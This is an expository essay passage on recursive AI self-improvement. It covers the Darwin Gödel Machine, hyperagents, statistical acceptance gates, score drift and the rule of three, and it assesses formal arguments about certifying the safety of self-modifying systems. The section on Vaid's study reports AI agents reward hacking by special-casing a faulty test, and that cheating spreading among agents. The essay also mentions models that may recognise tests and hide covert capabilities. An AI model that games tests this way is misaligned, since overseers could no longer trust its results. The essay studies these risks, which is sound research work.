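Lucas made the best-known argument that people can do something no program can in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). By Gödel's theorem, any consistent system of rules for proving facts about arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas held that a person can see that this statement is true, so the person's mind can't be that system. Putnam had pointed out in 1960 that the statement is true only if the system is consistent, so the person must first know that it is. Telling which systems are consistent is as hard as the halting problem,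 since a program that searches a system for a contradiction runs forever exactly when there is none. Nobody has shown that people can tell whether a system is consistent in general.

The examples in this section don't suggest that humans have a hidden general verifier either. Psychologists published findings that mostly failed to replicate. Experts at Bing proposed changes that usually didn't help. Kohavi and Thomke describe an employee's idea for displaying advertisements that managers put off for more than six months because it seemed unimportant. When an engineer tested it, it raised revenue by 12%.

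People made valuable contributions to the Bun port. Sumner chose the strategy, noticed the empty functions and knew what to do about them. This took skill and experience, but it doesn't show that no program could have them. Claude's reviewers were already finding subtle memory bugs. A sceptic may reasonably doubt that current AI systems could have run the whole project alone, but that doubt is about particular systems, and experiments can settle it.

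If people could judge every program correctly, a gate that consulted a person could be both sound and complete, which no automatic gate can be. An AI working with people could then have a guarantee that it could never have alone. That would be a strong reason to keep people involved, but it wouldn't show that an AI can't improve by itself, because improvement doesn't need that guarantee.

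## AI systems that change themselves on evidence

In the Bun port, a person chose the goal and decided when the evidence was good enough. Other AI systems run the self-improvement loop with less human help. In these systems, an AI agent edits its own code, tests score the result, and a fixed program selects which edits to keep.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) divides self-improving systems by what they change. Some retrain the underlying model. Others change only the scaffold, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. Scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to undo. Self-improving programs are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb, but it relied on its user to interpret the results and remove the bad rules.

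### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine needs a proof before it rewrites itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system it describes, the DGM, improves a coding agent, which is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Editing the agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself.

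The DGM keeps an archive of agents instead of a single incumbent. The archive starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. Each round then has five steps:

1. *Choice of parent.* The DGM picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. *Diagnosis.* A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
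3. *Self-edit.* The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. *Test.* The child attempts 10 tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. *Archiving.* The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

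If an agent has solved a share *a* of its tasks and has *c* working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c).

For example, an agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. An agent that solved 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. Only agents with a perfect score have no chance of being chosen.

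Endless loops are a practical risk because the agents write arbitrary Python. The instructions for the diagnosis forbid one common kind, and every run has a strict time limit.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions:

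| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The third row shows how much of the gain was recursive. When the first agent made every edit, the score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the edits added another 11 points. So most of the gain came from ordinary search, but a substantial part seems to have come from agents that had become better at improving agents.

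The archive mattered even more. Only about half of the children in the full DGM could still edit code, and many of the others were worse than their parents. Without an archive, one bad edit weakens the agent that has to make the next one. The archive also helps with the local maximum that worried LaForge. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a gate that accepted only immediate gains would have rejected both.

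Some of the measured gain was probably luck. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent solved 14.2% of tasks, about the same as on the 50-task sample, but the best agent solved only 30.7%, a smaller share than on the sample. The top scorer among dozens of agents on 50 tasks is likely to be one that those particular tasks happened to suit.

Still, more than doubling the score on mostly unseen tasks is a real improvement, and the changes were sensible. The agents gave themselves a tool for editing individual lines, and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Some of these gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best one scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the gain was only about one point with either of two other models.

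The DGM never changed the language model, the benchmark, the method of diagnosis, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping children. Zhang and colleagues say that agents could in principle rewrite the code that trains their model, but they left this for future work because of the computation required. The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks even without this step.

### Making the proposer editable

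An agent doesn't get better at editing its own code by getting better at writing poetry. The DGM's recursion therefore depends on the task being coding, and its diagnosis step was designed for coding too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*, first released in March and revised that November.

A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The system can therefore now change the proposer in the self-improvement loop. The first meta agent receives little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive works much as it does in the DGM.

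Zhang and colleagues tried the system on two tasks besides coding. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forwards and were then tested on writing one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test scores from five runs, where higher is better.

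| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The first meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM that researchers adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The first agent scored 0.0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from correcting the format. A fairer comparison is with a reviewing agent that other researchers had designed by hand, which scored 0.630. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant, but nobody had adapted the hyperagents to the tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, they improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's.

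The best evidence that the proposer itself improved comes from a task that the hyperagents had never practised, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues froze meta agents from the earlier runs and gave each 50 rounds to produce a good grader. When the first meta agent started from scratch, its best grader had a median score of 0.0, while hyperagents from the earlier runs produced graders that scored 0.630. Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that proposes changes. Transferring it alone produced a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the task agent produced a gain of 0.100.

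The improved meta agents had written their own tools for this work. One tool recorded every version's scores and calculated whether recent versions were improving. Another kept notes, for example that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that the next version should combine version 55's reasoning with version 64's better balance.

This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, but there is no sign yet of an intelligence explosion. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those that started from scratch reached 0.610 and those with earlier experience reached 0.640, a difference that could easily be chance. The earlier experience saved time but did not clearly raise the final score. The language model, the tasks and the scoring method also stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish "unbounded or self-accelerating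 improvement".

### Limiting the chance of any mistake

The DGM and the hyperagents use noisy tests, so a version with a higher score may not be better. The risk of accepting a worthless change grows with the number of changes tested. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a worthless change, and the system tries 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, later revised) describes a gate that keeps this total risk below a chosen limit. The gate tests the incumbent and the candidate on the same randomly drawn tasks. For each task, it subtracts the incumbent's score from the candidate's, which gives a difference between −1 and 1. The candidate's gain is the average difference over all the tasks that could be drawn, and the candidate is an improvement only if this gain is above zero.

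Before the k-th test, the gate sets an error allowance αₖ, the largest acceptable chance of passing a candidate that is not an improvement. The allowances must add up to at most δ, the limit on the total risk. One choice that works for an endless series of tests is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 0.05, the first three allowances are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and the whole series adds up to exactly 0.05.

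The chance that the gate ever accepts a non-improvement is then at most δ. To prove this, let Eₖ be the event that the k-th candidate is not an improvement and the gate accepts it.

- The k-th test is valid whatever happened before it, so the probability of Eₖ is at most αₖ.
- The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.
- So the probability that any of E₁, E₂, E₃, … happens is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which is at most δ.

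The events don't have to be independent, which is essential in a self-improvement loop because each verdict affects which candidates come next. (If the allowances depend on earlier results, the same proof works with their expected values.) So with probability at least 1 − δ, every change the gate accepts is an improvement, even in a series that never ends.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

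- The score and the distribution of tasks stay the same throughout.
- The proposer finishes the candidate before the gate draws the test tasks, and the draws are new ones.
- The gate sets each allowance before it sees any results, and failed or interrupted tests use up their allowances too.
- The program that the system adopts is exactly the one that the gate tested.
- The system cannot rewrite the evaluator, tamper with the test data or reset the record of allowances.

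The last assumption means the system can't rewrite everything. Wu and colleagues say any change to the evaluator needs a separate argument, because a certificate under the old rules doesn't cover it.

A gate that rejects everything also satisfies the guarantee, so it matters how much testing a real improvement needs in order to pass.

### How many tests a small gain needs

Suppose the gate runs n paired tests and accepts if the average difference is greater than √(2 ln(1/α)/n). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded results is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that a candidate with no real gain passes with probability at most α. It also implies that a candidate with a gain of g has an average above g − √(2 ln(1/β)/n) with probability at least 1 − β. The candidate therefore passes with at least that probability if g is greater than the sum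 of the two square roots, which means that

n > (2/g²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

Here β is the acceptable chance of missing the improvement. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Real gain | Paired tests that are enough |
|---|---|
| 0.04 (4 percentage points) | about 13,000 |
| 0.02 | about 53,000 |
| 0.01 | about 211,000 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of tests needed. Shrinking the allowance increases that number much less. With δ = 0.05, the tenth test has an allowance of 0.00045, and a gain of 0.02 then needs about 92,000 paired tests instead of 53,000.

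These numbers are enough for this test, but other tests can need far fewer tasks. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the two versions get opposite results on almost every task. Real versions of a program often agree on most tasks. Suppose the candidate alone succeeds on 3% of tasks, the incumbent alone succeeds on 1%, and the two agree on the rest, so the gain is 0.02. A test that counts only the disagreements can detect this gain with about 1,000 tasks, each run on both versions, because 30 wins against 10 losses would be very unlikely if the versions were equally good.

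Wu and colleagues used a test of this kind in a short experiment on an image classifier. The proposer continued the classifier's training at several speeds and submitted the most promising result. For each test, the gate drew 25,000 images at random, with repeats. In the first test, the candidate alone was right 3,941 times and the incumbent alone 954 times, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate, which was trained further from the first, had looked slightly better during development. But it alone was right only 401 times, compared with 405 for the first candidate alone, so the gate rejected it. On separate images, the first candidate had raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the second was only 0.04 percentage points better than the first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that two tests can't show how often the gate would make mistakes over hundreds of rounds.

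They also ran 2,000 simulated series of 40 rounds, in which a program adjusted the settings of a method for calculating areas under curves. A crude gate that accepted any change with a better score on eight tasks let through at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of the series, but still raised the average success rate from 47.2% to 75.8%. The gate with error allowances let through none and reached 77.7%, but used about nine times as many tests. An ordinary gate with a 5% error allowance for every test did just as well with slightly fewer tests. The strict guarantee therefore added little in this case, and even the crude gate achieved most of the possible gain.

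The allowances limit a loop that runs forever with tests of a fixed size. The probability that a candidate wins all 40 of 40 disagreements by luck is about one in a trillion. With δ = 0.05, the allowance falls below that after about 234,000 tests, and from then on even a perfect result on 40 tasks would not be enough for the candidate to be accepted. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the strength of the evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite. An endless series of accepted improvements under this rule needs tests that can supply stronger and stronger evidence.

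### Limiting the share of mistakes

A system that expects to accept hundreds of changes may be able to afford a few bad ones. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, therefore limit the *share* of accepted changes that are bad. Their gate is called TRUST, and their measure is the false evolution rate. For a chosen tolerance ε, this is the expected value of

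(accepted changes that lower the true score by ε or more) / (all accepted changes),

where the rate counts as zero if the gate accepts nothing. If a gate accepts ten changes and three of them do at least that much harm, the rate for that run is 30%.

TRUST starts with a total error budget and allots part of it to each test. Each test works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, task after task, that the candidate is not worse than the incumbent by ε or more. If the test's allowance is 0.05, the gate accepts the candidate once the gambler has 20 units, which would rarely happen if the candidate were that much worse. Each accepted change lets later tests use less of the budget, because one more mistake would be a smaller share of all accepted changes. A language model looks at each candidate and suggests how much of the budget to use on it. Bad suggestions may make TRUST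 miss improvements, but the limit on the error rate still holds.

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate with a higher average score on the test sample. They used two language models and tasks in multi-document question answering, reading comprehension and programming. The proposer changed only the scaffold. Each run had 30 rounds, and each test used up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. They used a separate set of 300 tasks to measure whether the accepted changes had helped.

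| Average over the six combinations | Greedy gate | TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that were not improvements | 45.59% | 2.78% |
| Final gain in score | 23.64 points | 24.84 points |
| Largest fall in score during a run | 4.96 points | 0.05 points |

The greedy gate gained almost as much as TRUST, and more in two of the six combinations, even though nearly half of the changes it accepted were not improvements. One reason is that it accepted 38% to 60% of the real improvements, depending on the combination, while TRUST accepted 11% to 21%. These systems improved by more than 23 points without the faultless gate that would be necessary under the strong version of the impossibility claim.

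However, these systems had plenty of room to improve, because Gao and colleagues had deliberately given them bad instructions. One instruction was to answer every question with the first title on the page. Fixing such obvious faults brings large gains, so a few bad changes do little damage. A well-tuned system would have smaller gains to make, and the same mistakes could easily outweigh them.

The greedy gate's mistakes could also be large. In one run, a change added an instruction for a programming agent to stop once its program would pass the first example in the problem. The new version did better on four of the 40 test tasks and worse on two, so the gate accepted it. On the 300 separate tasks, the average share of checks that programs passed fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

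TRUST's theorem guarantees less than its results show. Gao and colleagues set ε to 10 points and the error budget to 30%, so the theorem guarantees only that at most 30% of accepted changes, on average, will lose 10 points or more. The 2.78% figure counts every change that failed to help, and no theorem guarantees it. The theorem also assumes a limit on how much the scores overstate a candidate's performance when the gate reuses old test tasks, and Gao and colleagues have no method for working out that limit from the data. The tolerance is hard to avoid with so few tasks. When they set ε to zero in one of the six combinations, TRUST accepted no changes.

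Two gates based on earlier work by Wu and colleagues accepted only three changes in total across all the runs, because Hoeffding's inequality required large improvements. Even though Gao and colleagues allowed a total risk of 50%, a candidate would have had to beat the incumbent on a 40-task test by about 32 points in the first round and about 47 points by the tenth.

### Why the ban on randomised verifiers still holds

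Both statistical gates draw their test tasks at random, so the theorem of Moser and colleagues about randomised gates applies to them too. They don't contradict it, because their guarantees are weaker than those it rules out.

These systems may fail to accept an improvement. The gate with error allowances is stricter about non-improvements than the theorem requires, but it doesn't guarantee that every improvement will be accepted. Its sample-size formula covers only improvements with a gain of at least g, and however many tests the gate runs, some improvements could be too small to detect. The gate could instead keep testing until the evidence was clear, but it might then never stop if the candidate and the incumbent were exactly equally good.

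The guarantees also concern a different kind of score, average performance on a fixed distribution of tasks where the gate can observe a result for every task. In practice this requires a time limit. The theorem of Moser and colleagues uses a score that depends on what a program would eventually do, however long it took. If the list of tasks is finite and the programs make no random choices, random sampling just replaces the exhaustive checking in Theorem 3 and takes less computation.

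The self-defeating candidate from Theorem 1 shows how the two results are compatible. Suppose a candidate calculates the probability that the gate will accept it, then performs badly if that probability is more than α and well otherwise. If the probability were more than α, the gate would accept a non-improvement more often than the guarantee allows. So the probability is at most α, the candidate performs well, and the gate almost always rejects a real improvement, which the guarantee allows. With a time limit on each task, the candidate runs out of time, as it did in Theorem 3, so rejecting it is correct.

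## What checks miss when changes accumulate

The statistical gates limit how often a bad change passes by luck. But they are based on the change's score, so they offer no protection when the score misses something important. A loop may then accept a long series of changes, each with good evidence behind it, and end up with a worse system than it started with. This can happen when the tests stop too early to reveal the damage from a change, when the proposer learns to pass the tests without doing the task, or when the failures that matter are too rare to appear in testing.

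### A rising score and falling ability

Drift is a fall in the true score over a series of accepted changes that each raise the bounded score. Moser and colleagues prove that drift can happen even when the gate judges the bounded score perfectly, which their theorem on limited gates permits.

A program is given ten tasks, each with a time limit. At first it solves all ten, but always slightly too late, so its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update makes it solve task 1 immediately but fail task 10. The second speeds up task 2 but makes the program fail task 9, and so on.

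| Updates accepted | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate misses the damage because a late answer and a wrong answer both score zero. This happens even though nobody is trying to fool the gate and none of the programs refers to itself or to the gate. Drift matters only where late answers have some value, because if users would never wait past the time limit, every update did help them.

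A test with a time limit long enough for the slow answers would reveal the loss, with the six programs scoring 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest a short limit in each round and a longer one from time to time. The loop also has to keep its old versions so that it can undo any damage the longer test reveals. The longer test would still miss losses on tasks that take longer than its own limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

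This form of drift can't push the true score below the bounded score, because any program that solves a task in time has solved it. If a sixth update raised the bounded score to 6, the true score would also have to rise to at least 6. This guarantee no longer holds once a program can pass a test without solving the task.

### Tests that the proposer learns to pass

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how it spreads among AI agents that can see each other's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Writing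 code that returned the wrong answer just for that test's input, for example, counted as cheating.

Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' previous submissions that showed whether the automatic tests had accepted each one. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some agents cheated even with an empty record when the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

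A rejected cheat can still show other agents how to pass the test if it stays in the record. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. When the record showed a cheat as accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed that decision cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 if they received one and 2 if they received two. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

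Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, the share of agents cheating had risen from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. The spread also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

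These rates probably overstate what would happen in ordinary work, because honest code could never pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models' weights also stayed fixed throughout. But a self-improving system often keeps a record of accepted changes for its proposer to build on, and one wrongly accepted cheat in that record could make the next more likely. If a gate misjudges 5% of candidates in the first round, that rate may not hold in later rounds.

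A longer time limit exposes drift but not this cheat, which passes at any limit. Error budgets don't help either, because the cheat really does raise the score. The remedy is a better test. Vaid suggests labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests and honest agents have had a chance to object.

### Failures too rare for the tests to meet

Even an honest proposer and a test that measures exactly the right thing leave a problem with rare failures. Suppose a system fails on a fraction r of the tasks it will meet in use, and its developers try it on n of those tasks, chosen independently at random. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when

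n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r, so r is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, the chance of a clean run would have been less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, n clean trials show only that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

After a thousand trials without a failure, a failure rate of 0.3% is still possible. To lower that bound to one in a million, the developers need about three million trials without a failure. A system that fails once in a million tasks and handles ten million tasks a day will fail about ten times a day.

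The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A fault that appears only in leap years won't show up in tests run in 2027, however many are run. An AI system may also behave differently if it can detect a test, in which case trials without failures reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere.

Self-improvement requires more testing, because failure-free trials of the old version don't count towards the new one unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect the relevant behaviour. Bounding the failure rate at one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failure-free trials for one version and 30 million for a hundred versions.

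### Faults that build up unseen

Yampolskiy worries that faults too slight to affect performance could accumulate from one version to the next, as mutations do in living things. He suggests that enough of them might eventually make the system malfunction, misjudge its successors or break down completely.

Whether this happens depends on how the faults combine. Suppose every update adds a fault that causes one failure in 100,000 tasks, and the gate tests each version on 10,000 new tasks and rejects it if it fails even once. The first faulty version has a 90% chance of passing. The second fails twice as often, the third three times as often, and the chance that all of the first ten pass is only about 0.4%. Faults whose failure rates add up become easier to detect as they accumulate, provided the gate tests the whole system and not just the latest change.

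Yampolskiy's worry is more serious for faults that have no effect until they combine. For example, an update might break the code that a program uses to restore lost files from a backup. No test fails, because no files go missing during the tests. Fifty versions later, another update makes the program lose a file now and then. This would be only a nuisance if the program could still restore the files, but they are now lost permanently. Engineers can look for such dormant faults by deliberately deleting files during tests, but only if they think to do so.

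A fault in the gate can do more damage than the same fault elsewhere, because it may let later faults through. If the system cannot modify the gate, it cannot introduce such faults, but it could still find existing ones.

### Why safety is harder to check than ability

Average performance can improve even when some changes are mistakes. The systems with a greedy gate, for example, improved a great deal even though many of the changes the gate accepted didn't help. Many safety properties can't be averaged this way, because good performance on other tasks doesn't make up for one disaster.

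Suppose an assistant completes 80% of its tasks and never destroys a user's data. A new version completes 90%, but destroys all of the user's data on one task in 100,000. A few hundred tests of each version would usually be enough to show that the new one is more capable. Ruling out a rate of data loss that high would take about 300,000 trials without data loss, and a gate that ran only 300 trials would have a 99.7% chance of detecting none.

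Penalizing the disaster heavily in the score doesn't avoid this. If a completed task scores 1 and losing all of a user's data scores −100,000, the new version's true score drops from 0.9 to about −0.1 per task. But the 300 tests will almost certainly not include the disaster, so they will still give a score of about 0.9.

Mistakes about ability are also easier to reverse. If a new version turns out to write worse code, its developers can go back to the old one, but going back after a disaster doesn't undo the disaster. So the evidence that self-improvement can raise average ability with an unreliable gate doesn't show that it can do so safely.

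### Does a safety property survive self-modification?

Proof avoids the problem of rare failures, because a proof can cover every input. Gumbau Mezquita argues that it can't do so for a general system that keeps changing. He models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns the text of any program into the text of its successor, and he assumes the following:

- Programs that compute the same function have successors that compute the same function.
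- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

He proves that no algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether the rewrite leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "this program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe". The property is semantic by the first assumption. It is also non-trivial, because the silent program has it and the program in the third assumption doesn't.

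The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger corollary from it. He says that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a program will be safe, even if the current version is known to be safe. He adds that an algorithm can certify a series of versions as permanently safe only if, from some point on, every version computes the same thing. He regards a system that has stopped changing like this as no longer general, and concludes that only narrow systems can be certified as permanently safe.

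His own illustration contradicts the first claim. In it, "safe" means "stops on every input", and the rule produces a successor that can answer only input 0. The successor of a safe program is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is always right. The theorem still applies, but only because no algorithm can decide which programs were safe to begin with.

Other rules do make the question undecidable even for safe programs, and one of these also provides a counterexample to the second claim. Call a program safe if it correctly outputs whether each of 0, 1, 2 and 3 is prime and never gives a wrong answer about any other number. The successor of a program works like this:

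- On 0, it gives the correct answer at once.
- On 100, it runs the old program on 100, waits for an answer and gives the opposite one.
- On any other number, it waits for the old program to answer the previous number (99 in the case of 101) and then gives the correct answer.

This rule meets all three assumptions. A safe program's successor is unsafe if and only if the original program ever answers 100, and no algorithm can determine whether it will for every safe program.

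Now suppose the first program in a series answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 correctly and runs forever on every other input. The second version also answers 4, the third also answers 5, and so on forever, skipping 100. Every version is safe because the first doesn't answer 100, and each later version answers it only if its predecessor did. This short proof covers the whole series, even though each version computes something different from the last.

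The corollary fails because it repeats the quantifier error. Gumbau Mezquita argues that certifying each step in one series of programs would contradict his theorem. But the theorem concerns an algorithm that must be right about every program, and a single series may contain only programs that are easy to judge.

The ability to compute anything doesn't determine how an AI would choose its rewrites. A truly general AI may still rewrite itself in ways nobody could foresee, as a defender could argue, and then no such proof would be available. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if the system can make only certain kinds of change, which would somewhat reduce its capacity to improve. Another option is to keep one part fixed, such as the output judge that Melo and colleagues suggest, and leave most of the system free to change. The outputs will keep passing the check whatever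 happens to the rest, provided the system can't alter the judge or bypass it.

Another option is to renew the certificate after each change. Yampolskiy notes that a proof of safety applies only to particular source code, but suspects that proving slightly modified code safe may be easier than starting from scratch. Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking takes time, so a system that doesn't wait for the result will run for a while as an unchecked version.

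He also shows that for any schedule of finite tests fixed in advance, there is a series of versions that passes every test and is unsafe at every stage. For example, if the tests so far cover inputs 0 to t, the current version behaves well on those and badly on all the others. The construction requires that the tests be known beforehand and that the verifier look only at outputs. Tests drawn at random after the candidate is finished would soon expose a version that misbehaves on most inputs, though the rule of three still applies. A verifier that reads the code can sometimes prove that a version behaves well on untested inputs.

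Gumbau Mezquita also says that his results don't show self-modifying systems to be unsafe, and that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

### The evidence about Anthropic's models

AI developers currently answer that question with a mixture of tests, monitoring and argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means an AI pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. It argues, partly from the company's experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. That inference depends on the assumption that nothing important has changed between the old models and the new ones. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

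Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this assessment for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up their review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Both can be true, since a conclusion can be right even if the method behind it is weak.

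They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assesses the company's reasoning but does not independently test its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing.

Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", though it concedes that their covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Successful self-improvement would weaken any safety argument that relies on a model's limited ability. A model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims. But each more capable version needs new evidence that it is still too weak, or a different argument for its safety.

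## Ceilings on what self-improvement can reach

If mathematics limited how capable a self-improving system could become, the argument that an AI is safe because it is weak would hold for longer. Computability theory does limit which problems a system can solve, how much information it can gain by itself, and how far anyone can predict its progress. Whether these limits matter depends on how close a useful system would have to come to them.

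### A rewritten program is still a program

No program decides the halting problem, so no chain of rewrites can produce one that does. A system can't avoid this limit by using different versions for different inputs or by rewriting the gate that approves its changes, because an ordinary program could simulate the whole process, from the first version to the final answer. If the process always stopped with the right answer, the simulating program would decide the halting problem.

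A chain can still keep getting better at the halting problem forever. Suppose version n runs a given program for n steps and outputs "never stops" if the program is still running. Each version is right about every program its predecessor was right about, plus some others. The chain decides the halting problem in the limit, in Gold and Putnam's sense, but no single version is right about every program.

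In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu list a theorem of this kind among the main limits on an intelligence explosion. They take it to mean that internal revision alone never produces the "qualitative capability jump" that accounts of self-improvement casually assume. The theorem comes from Lu's *The Computational Boundary of Inference* (2026), an earlier version of the paper that treats outside help as a resource.

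Lu sorts problems into layers. The layer of a resource A contains every problem that a program could solve if it could look up answers in A. With no resource, this is just the decidable problems. Lu proves three things about layers:

- If a program rewrites itself any finite number of times, by a rule that belongs to its layer, every version solves only problems in that layer.
- Gold and Putnam's result about revisable answers holds for every layer, with an oracle for the halting problem of programs that can query its resource. That problem always lies outside the layer.
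- If a successor keeps its predecessor's resource and can also solve, without help, a problem outside the predecessor's layer, it belongs to a strictly higher layer.

The proofs are short and correct, but they constrain an intelligence explosion only if the explosion requires leaving a layer. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to outperform people at what people do, and nobody has shown that people can do anything outside the lowest layer. That layer includes both a chess program that loses to beginners and one that beats every grandmaster. Lu accepts that a system may improve dramatically without leaving its layer.

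Training shows even more clearly that a model's ability can improve without a change of layer. Lu's original paper presents training as the main way developers build outside guidance into a stronger successor. Lu's later point about finite records implies that training data alone can't lift a model out of its layer. Yet training has turned models that could barely write a sentence into models that prove new theorems. Lu also observes that an agent could design all its own successors and stay in one layer forever, while a program that gained access to a better source of answers could move up without any change to its code.

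### Does intelligence have a level?

Some undecidable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy sorts them by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate before a condition that an algorithm can check.

| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | An algorithm can answer it | Does program p stop on input 0 within 1,000 steps? |
| Σ₁ | Is there a t such that …? | Does p ever stop on input 0? |
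| Π₁ | Is it true for every t that …? | Does p run for ever on input 0? |
| Σ₂ | Is there an x such that for every t …? | Is there an input on which p runs for ever? |
| Π₂ | Is there, for every x, a t such that …? | Does p stop on every input? |

The hierarchy continues with Σ₃, Π₃ and so on. Even a program with an oracle for every question on one level could not decide every question on the next.

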